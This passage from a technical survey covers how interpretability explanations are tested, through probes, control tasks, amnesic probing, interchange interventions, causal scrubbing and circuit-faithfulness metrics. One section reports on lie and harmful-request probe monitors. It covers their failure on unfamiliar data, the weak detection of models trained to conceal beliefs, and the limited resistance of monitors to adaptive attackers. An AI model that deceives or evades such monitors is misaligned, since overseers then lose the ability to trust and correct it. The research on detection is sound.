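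An accurate average may also fail to describe any single case well. An estimate that the 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time does not identify the inputs it gets wrong. The estimate could be right by accident, if the deduction overestimates the network's accuracy on rising sequences and underestimates it by the same amount on falling ones. Requiring estimates for many random contexts makes such accidents less likely, but the score is still an average over contexts.

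ARC has long hoped to go further and detect when a network produces a good-looking output by an unusual mechanism, which would mean judging a single case. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain low average loss. Compact proofs do better at judging single cases. The method Wu and colleagues used for groups certifies that the network is right on particular inputs, and its bound on accuracy is the share of inputs it certifies. The proof does not establish whether the network is right on the other inputs.

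## Information that is present but not used

Accuracy estimates and proofs concern what a network will output. A probe instead predicts a label that people have attached to the network's input or answer, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a statement is a lie. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes an activation *x* and computes

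*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until *p* is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe then labels new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the property. The common mistake is to conclude that the network uses this information.

Suppose explanation A of the XOR network is right, and two of the three neurons in the last hidden layer hold *a* OR *b* and *a* AND *b*. The third holds a copy of *a*, but its outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the output. A probe on this layer would still recover *a* perfectly. Someone who concluded from this that the network uses *a* at this point would wrongly reject explanation A, whose variables don't record which bit was on.

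### Random labels as a baseline

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

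For comparison, Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe can only memorise each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
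|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which researchers had taken to mean that the first represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may do well on the first layer because it can easily identify the word there and recall its usual tag.

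Critics questioned whether random tags are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word like "love" the same tag, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike in real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels, which is false because any activation that identifies a word also determines its random tag.

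### A charge for complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a number of bits. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. In one version of the method, she sends them in portions:

1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the examples without using a probe.
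2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next, larger portion. The better the predictions, the fewer bits she needs.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The total length is

L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in the next portion)

where *t*₁ is the number of examples in the first portion, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on everything sent so far. A probe that finds a simple rule after a few examples makes the message short. One that has to memorise keeps paying for each new word.

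On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The difference in message length was much clearer, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the word vectors that ELMo starts from, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their message was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten versions of the probe, comparing accuracy on these word vectors led to the wrong conclusion eight times, while comparing message length never did. A second method, which counts the probe's weights directly in the message length, produced similar results. It cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

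Description length, like ARC's surprise accounting, adds the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to specify whatever the rule fails to predict. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly argues for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, since researchers can game either measure alone. But the idle neuron in the XOR example would pass any such test, because a very simple probe can read *a* from it.

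### Properties the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode information that does not help with their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision, and others on the same amount of ordinary data.

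Probes could read tense about equally well from networks trained on either kind of data. In the simplest type of network, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, probe accuracy was 82.2% when tense was useless for the training task and 82.4% when it might have helped, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61% for both kinds of training data.

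They also built an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings of *a*'s and *b*'s began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, because a network cannot use information that its activations don't contain. Inferring from a probe's failure that the information is absent requires a probe powerful enough to find it, since a linear probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

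### Removing the property

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can delete it and see what happens to the outputs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from every activation the directions on which the probe relies.
3. Train new probes and repeat, until they do no better than always guessing the most common label.
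4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare its outputs with the originals.

Deleting many directions might harm the model's predictions whatever information those directions contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

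| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe detected where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm the network's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), although six is a very small sample.

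The result for phrases depends on the task and the layer. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why it was right so often. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, BERT got 57.7% right. Removing information about where phrases start reduced this to 56.9%, slightly below the 57.5% after removing random directions. Removing that information from some of the middle layers reduced accuracy more. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and rely on them little by the last layer.

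A large drop is also hard to interpret, because removing a property can remove whatever correlates with it. Deleting the 45 tags meant removing 585 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by supplying the correct tags separately and retraining the final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the missing tags could account for most of the damage. For grammatical relations between words, it recovered only to 73.8%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the comparison with random directions and found that in two of three cases they did more damage than the original removal method. They did not do more damage than mean projection or LEACE, which are newer and more precise. The finding casts doubt on some of the original evidence that BERT uses a property, but supports the general approach.

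### What later researchers adopted

Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues' survey recommends them for checking probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to models that reason in writing. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

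Fewer researchers seem to have adopted description length, though *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it. Intervention became the most important of the three remedies, and researchers now often swap in activations from other inputs (interchange interventions) instead of deleting a property. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger distinguishes predicting, controlling and understanding models, and recommends probes for prediction and interventions for understanding. Geiger notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe only measures how much information an activation carries about a concept.

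### Probes for deception and harmful intent

Many recent probes are meant to detect lies or dangerous requests, and they usually do very well on the kind of data they were trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and got over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On harmful prompts from two new datasets, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%, so the probes misclassified most of them as harmless.

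A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had a language model make harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". In one test with a Llama model, the probe correctly classified only 20.6% of these as harmless. It got 96.0% right when the same harmless requests were phrased differently. The probe had learned the wording of the harmful prompts in its training data.

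Deception probes can also fail to use information that is present. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard probe on ten datasets. It had been trained on true statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its average AUROC was 0.689, and on one dataset it was 0.374, worse than chance. Probes trained separately on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the new data scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only 100 directions found in the role-play data, so the information was there, but the original probe relied on directions that didn't carry over.

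Some probes track something other than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on cases where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model is told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate the true answer "(13)" above "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction. Another test makes the false answer more likely, and a third has the model play a character who believes it. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on data that included answers conflicting with instructions, so better training data can fix at least the confusions that researchers think to test for.

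Probes have done worst on models trained to lie, which are closer to what safety researchers fear. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they held the belief. They tested two probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers. When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

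### What a monitor needs

A probe can be useful as an alarm even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects, just as a barometer is useful although it doesn't cause storms. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes perform as well as a language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model appeared to produce fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

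The recent failures mostly support this reply, because they are failures to generalise. A network may well use information about whether it is obeying, so showing that it uses a probe's signal would not reveal that the probe detects obedience instead of truth. Tests on new kinds of input would expose the problem, and improving the probe's design can also help. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging over tokens dilutes the signal from a small harmful part. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead improved the results, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

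How reliable the signal must be depends on the claim it has to support. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can be one auditing tool among many, even if they only detect something correlated with lying, which they call the "weak hope". They consider the "strong hope", that lie detectors can justify high confidence about what a model believes, well out of reach of current methods.

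Whether the network uses a signal could still matter indirectly to a monitor, if signals that drive a behaviour are more likely to accompany it in new situations. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) hope to find the components that a model uses to produce deception. They compared activations from honest and deceptive characters and trained probes on the few directions that best separated the two, which improved results on new datasets in most cases. Better transfer is indirect evidence that the model uses those directions. Yoo and Skapars also got better transfer by selecting directions, but they acknowledge that they did not ablate their directions to check whether the model depends on them.

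## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

Deleting a property from a network's activations can show that the network depends on it, but not how the network uses it. Interchange interventions test more specific claims. A researcher runs the network on one input while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another input, then checks whether the explanation predicts the resulting output.

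### Swapping values between two inputs

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed the theory behind these tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as intervening on the matching parts of the network. Researchers test this as follows:

1. Write the explanation as an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
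2. Map each variable to the activations that supposedly carry its value.
3. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source input.
4. Run the network on the base input, but give the corresponding activations the values they have on the source input.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree. Repeat with other variables and other pairs of inputs.

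An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the intermediate sum in the base run with the one from the source run, 4 + 5 = 9, should give 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is good evidence for the hypothesis, because 14 is not the correct sum for either input.

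The XOR network can only output 0 or 1, so the inputs have to be chosen with more care. With (0,0) as the base input and (1,1) as the source, its two explanations make different predictions:

| Values from the source input | Output under A | Output under B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| P (or R) | 1 | 0 |
| Q (or S) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Under A, P is 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input, so replacing the base value of P with the source value gives 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. Under B, R and S are 0 on both inputs. If the last hidden layer carries only R and S, its neurons have the same values on both inputs, and no swap in that layer can change the output. So a single swap there that changes the output to 1 would rule out this version of B. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) test A in the same way, because P and Q have the same values on both.

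The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (number of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (number of swaps)

Suppose the network works as A describes, with one neuron for P and one for Q. Explanation A then scores 100%. If someone tests B by mapping R to the first neuron and S to the second, B correctly predicts the results of 20 of the 32 possible single-variable swaps, or 62.5%. But eight of the 32 swap an input with itself, which changes nothing. B gets 12 of the other 24 right, which is no better than chance, even though it predicts the intact network's outputs perfectly.

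Swaps also reveal information that a network contains but doesn't use. For example, the idle neuron holds a copy of *a*, but replacing its value never changes the output.

An intermediate accuracy can be hard to interpret even with a baseline. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula (*x* AND *y*) OR *z*, where each letter stands for a simple comparison between two tokens. They looked for activations that carry the final answer, and one candidate in a middle layer had an accuracy of about 0.78. They then grouped the inputs by whether swapping the activation between them worked. In the group that the hypothesis explained well, *x* AND *y* was nearly always false, so the answer was just *z*, and an activation that tracked only *z* would look like the answer there. When they made *x* AND *y* a separate variable and repeated the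 procedure, they eventually recovered the whole formula.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by making many swaps at once. The researcher replaces every activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from the inputs that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

Suppose a network takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, one component checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another checks the second number in the same way, a later component combines the two results with OR, and nothing else matters. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the test can replace the first component's activation with the one from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. Components that supposedly don't matter can take their values from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and draws new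 inputs at each step, so a single run can combine activations from many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research resamples activations instead of setting them to zero because people who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the behaviour, not that the network would work without it. Resampling replaces the component's activation with one from another input, which keeps everything typical of the component's activations and removes only their connection to the current input.

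Redwood Research measured an explanation's success by the loss it recovered, relative to a baseline in which the network's answers are shuffled among the inputs. In a small transformer with two attention layers, a simple, well-known explanation of how two kinds of attention head continue repeated text recovered only 35% of the loss on text where repetition was likely to help. After the team added further pathways, the explanation recovered 86%.

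The team also tested its explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The explanation had three parts:

1. Three attention heads send the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The third checks that no opening bracket stays unclosed.
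2. The two heads that compare the numbers get this information from the position of the first bracket.
3. The third head gets its information from every position, by checking the nesting depth there.

| What was tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Part 1 of the explanation | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| All three parts | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
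| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

A program could score higher than 72% without explaining anything. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the loss of the scrubbed network. On this scale, it would recover 87% of the loss.

The team acknowledged that it should have included this comparison, but still considered the result meaningful. Scrubbing preserves the network's confidence, and each mistake by a very confident network adds a lot to its loss. The team expected rescaling the scrubbed network's probabilities to bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy figures support this, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The explanation therefore explains some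 of the network's behavior, though much less than one might infer from the 72% figure.

A few months later, one of the authors wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author proposed using causal scrubbing to search for explanations and judging them by a separate practical test, such as whether they help someone find inputs that fool the network.

### Errors that cancel out

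A false hypothesis can also get a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests the method on small hand-built programs whose workings are known. The method often worked well. For example, on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, hypotheses further from the true order produced a larger loss after scrubbing.

It failed on a program with a systematic error. The program receives three digits and a fourth number that is either 1 or −1, and should output their sum, but always gives a result that is 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the fourth number. To test this, the researchers replaced the fourth number with one from a random input:

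- Half of the time, the new number is the same as the old one, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time, a 1 becomes −1, which lowers the result by 2 and makes it correct.
- A quarter of the time, a −1 becomes 1, which raises the error to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, although half of the individual results have changed. Changes are more likely to cancel out like this when the original program performs badly, because a wrong swap can then improve some answers. If a network is always right, any change to its answers can only increase the loss.

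The remedy is to compare the results input by input, which Redwood Research had begun to do by the time the problems were published. Another option is to compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the intact network's, ignoring the correct answers. In the example above, the two outputs differ by 2 on half of the inputs. In a stricter version, an adversary chooses the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis permits.

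Redwood Research had preferred the average loss because some of a network's behaviour is noise, and comparing outputs directly penalises an explanation for leaving the noise out. A commenter on the 2023 post replied that what looks like noise on one set of inputs may matter on another. For example, a memorised rule that neither helps nor harms on the test data could ruin the network's performance elsewhere. The average can therefore be good enough if the explanation only has to account for performance on familiar data, but the direct comparison is safer if it has to support predictions about new situations.

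### Predictions about an altered network

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both alter a network's internals but still score its output. In a comment on the 2023 post, one of the developers of causal scrubbing described the method as a way to compute a prediction made by the hypothesis, and pointed out that false hypotheses can make true predictions. Geiger and colleagues note that interchange intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input.

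Causal faithfulness, as researchers usually measure it, is therefore a broader form of output fidelity. The explanation has to predict the outputs of the intact network and of many altered versions of it. Its score depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. Explanation B would score 100% if the researcher only swapped inputs with themselves, but it drops to chance when the swaps involve different inputs.

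Researchers could test an explanation without using outputs by comparing its intermediate values with the network's activations. Like probing, though, this shows only what information the activations contain.

More interventions don't always make a better test, because some put the network into states that no input produces. Copying Q's value from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0) gives P = 0 and Q = 1, which would mean that both bits are on and that neither is. Under explanation A, the output should be 0. But this combination never occurs in training, so the network could output 1 even if A is exactly right about all four real inputs. Redwood Research gave a similar reason for being wary of swaps that are meant to change the network's behaviour, and it built causal scrubbing from swaps that should preserve that behaviour. As a result, causal scrubbing never checks whether changing a variable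 changes the output in the way the hypothesis implies.

### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method.

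They retested the GPT-2 small circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John at the shop, where the right answer is "Mary". Its score is the share of the network's preference for "Mary" over "John" that the circuit preserves:

score = (*F*_Mary − *F*_John) / (*M*_Mary − *M*_John) × 100%

*M* is the full network's scores for the two names before it turns them into probabilities, and *F* is the scores after the ablation. The original researchers had replaced the components outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences about three different people, and reported 87%.

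Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one. Scores were lower with resampling than with averaging. They were also lower when the components were ablated at every position in the sentence rather than only at specific positions. Ablating connections between components instead of whole components gave much higher scores. The original hypothesis specified both connections and positions, and the version that best matched it had a median score well above 100%.

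Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Suppose the network's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 138%. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can again hide errors in both directions.

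Some of these differences arise because the methods test different claims. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

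They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter *x*. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information, so the circuit needs the connection only if ablation replaces its value with zeros, which removes the information. Earlier researchers had graded three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on resampling against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and all three had seemed to make mistakes. Versions of all three that ablate connections scored perfectly when graded against the circuit that is correct under resampling.

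Researchers may also report a high score for one circuit and interpret a smaller one. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in their 2024 work on autoencoder latents scored only 0.21 on a scale where 1 means preserving all of the behaviour.

### Circuits in networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a stricter ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To test a circuit, they replaced each activation outside it with that activation's average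 over all training text. These averages contain no information about the specific task, so the circuit has to supply everything that distinguishes the task from any other piece of code.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another records whether they are single or double, and an attention head copies this record to the end of the string.

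The team selected each circuit by training it to reach a target loss under this same ablation, so its success on this test is partly guaranteed. They also adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's final scores, much as Redwood Research had suggested for its bracket network, though the team says it is unclear whether this is principled. Two other tests are more informative. In one, they ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, and performance on the task collapsed. In the other, they used one circuit to predict mistakes that nobody had yet observed.

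That circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the network close too many. Both changes caused the predicted errors in the full network, and lengthening the list also did so in ordinary networks of similar ability. This is the practical test that the Redwood author had called for. It needs no intervention inside the network, and the explanation predicts errors that a plain description of the task would not.

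Gao and colleagues still say that full confidence in their circuits would require some variant of causal scrubbing. Their sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary networks of the same ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applies the idea to single weights. It describes when each weight matters and scores each description by how much of the weight's ablation effect the description accounts for.

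### Replacement models

For large networks, researchers often trace circuits in a substitute that is easier to read. A cross-layer transcoder learns to imitate all of a transformer's MLP blocks together. Each of its latents reads the running total at one layer and can add to the imitated outputs of that layer's block and all later ones:

*ŷ*_m = Σ *W*_(ℓ→m) *z*_ℓ, summed over all layers ℓ up to *m*

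Here *z*_ℓ holds the latents that read from layer ℓ, *W*_(ℓ→m) holds the directions they write at layer *m*, and *ŷ*_m is the imitation of that layer's block. The resulting circuits are shorter because one latent can perform a computation that the network repeats over several layers.

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every MLP block. Barez and colleagues report that this model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which keeps the original network's attention patterns on that prompt and adds the difference between each block's true output and the transcoder's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the local model matches the original exactly because these added terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses.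 The match is therefore not evidence for the explanation, which also leaves out how the network decides where to attend.

The evidence has to come from interventions on the original network. In the best-known example, from 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the local replacement model, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which together with latents for capitals led to "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the activity for Texas in the original network with activity for California, and the network answered "Sacramento".

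This works like an interchange intervention on a two-step algorithm that first finds the state and then its capital. We would not expect a network that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin to answer "Sacramento", so the result is good evidence that the intermediate step exists and matters. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the traced circuit, including how much the direct route contributes. It also covers only one kind of question.

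Gao and colleagues ran a similar check on a different kind of replacement, a sparse network trained alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse network's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the ordinary network, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

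Without such checks, a transcoder can reproduce a block's outputs using a different computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits this warning to Chris Olah of Anthropic and mentions shortcuts and memorised cases as possible ways this could happen. Suppose a block computes the absolute value of a number, and the number 3 is very common in the training data. A transcoder could learn a latent that activates on values near 3 and always outputs 3. This is correct when the input is 3, but if the input is raised to 3.1, the block outputs 3.1 while the transcoder still outputs 3.

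One proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, also trains the transcoder to match the block's derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This again widens the set of outputs that must match, to include those after very small interventions. Jacobian matching should catch the latent for 3, but it only compares behaviour close to inputs that occur in training.

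Researchers still infer a shared mechanism from similar outputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP blocks it studies in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders. In a visual comparison across ten prompts, composition and style stayed much the same while fine details changed, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. One type of circuit did not appear in that model, and the paper takes the match to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. The match makes large transcoder errors unlikely, but the transcoders could still have produced the same tokens without the missing circuit. Interventions on the original model would be needed to tell whether it lacks the circuit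 or the transcoders missed it.

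## Whether interventions single out one explanation

An interchange intervention can refute an explanation by producing an output that the explanation does not predict. But if several incompatible explanations predict every output correctly, the interventions do not show which of them is true. This is usually the case in networks small enough to search exhaustively, and researchers have found related problems in language models.

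### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues kept their XOR network small so that they could list its possible explanations systematically. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

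| What they searched for | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| Perfect placements of the two algorithms in the network | 159 |

The numbers are large partly because a single neuron can often be read in several ways. Suppose a neuron adds *a* and *b*, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 on the four inputs. It can be read as OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", or as AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both readings fit the activations, and the choice between them affects what the later neurons appear to compute.

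The 85 circuits are probably not 85 different mechanisms, because adding an idle neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit. The result for the algorithms is stronger evidence that interventions can fail to single out one explanation, because both algorithms had placements that passed the interchange test without error.

When Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained on various logic gates, they found more explanations in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 in searches that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it leaves fewer neurons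 idle, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run such a search on a whole language model, so we don't know how many explanations it would find there.

Explanations A and B can both pass in the same network. Suppose the first hidden layer has one neuron for *a* OR *b*, one for *a* AND *b*, and one that copies *a*. In the second layer, one neuron is on when the copy of *a* is on and the AND neuron is off, so it computes B's variable R. Another is on when the OR neuron is on and the other two first-layer neurons are off, so it computes S. The output is R OR S. Explanation B then passes every swap in the second layer. Explanation A passes every swap in the first layer if the researcher assigns P to the OR neuron and the copy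 of *a* together, and Q to the AND neuron.

A swap can therefore rule out B at one place in a network without ruling it out elsewhere. In this example A and B are compatible, because each correctly describes a different layer. Méloux and colleagues would still classify them as incompatible, because A and B name different variables for the same behaviour. Some of the explanations the paper counted may be compatible in this way, but an interchange accuracy of 100% is not enough to tell which.

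### When the map does the work

In larger networks, a variable rarely has neurons of its own. Researchers therefore train a reversible map φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and they assign each variable to some of those coordinates. To swap a variable, they take its coordinates from φ(*h*_source), take all the other coordinates from φ(*h*_base), and convert the combined list *z* back into an activation:

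*h*′ = φ⁻¹(*z*)

They then run the rest of the network on *h*′. Training adjusts φ until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as well as possible. Usually φ is a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

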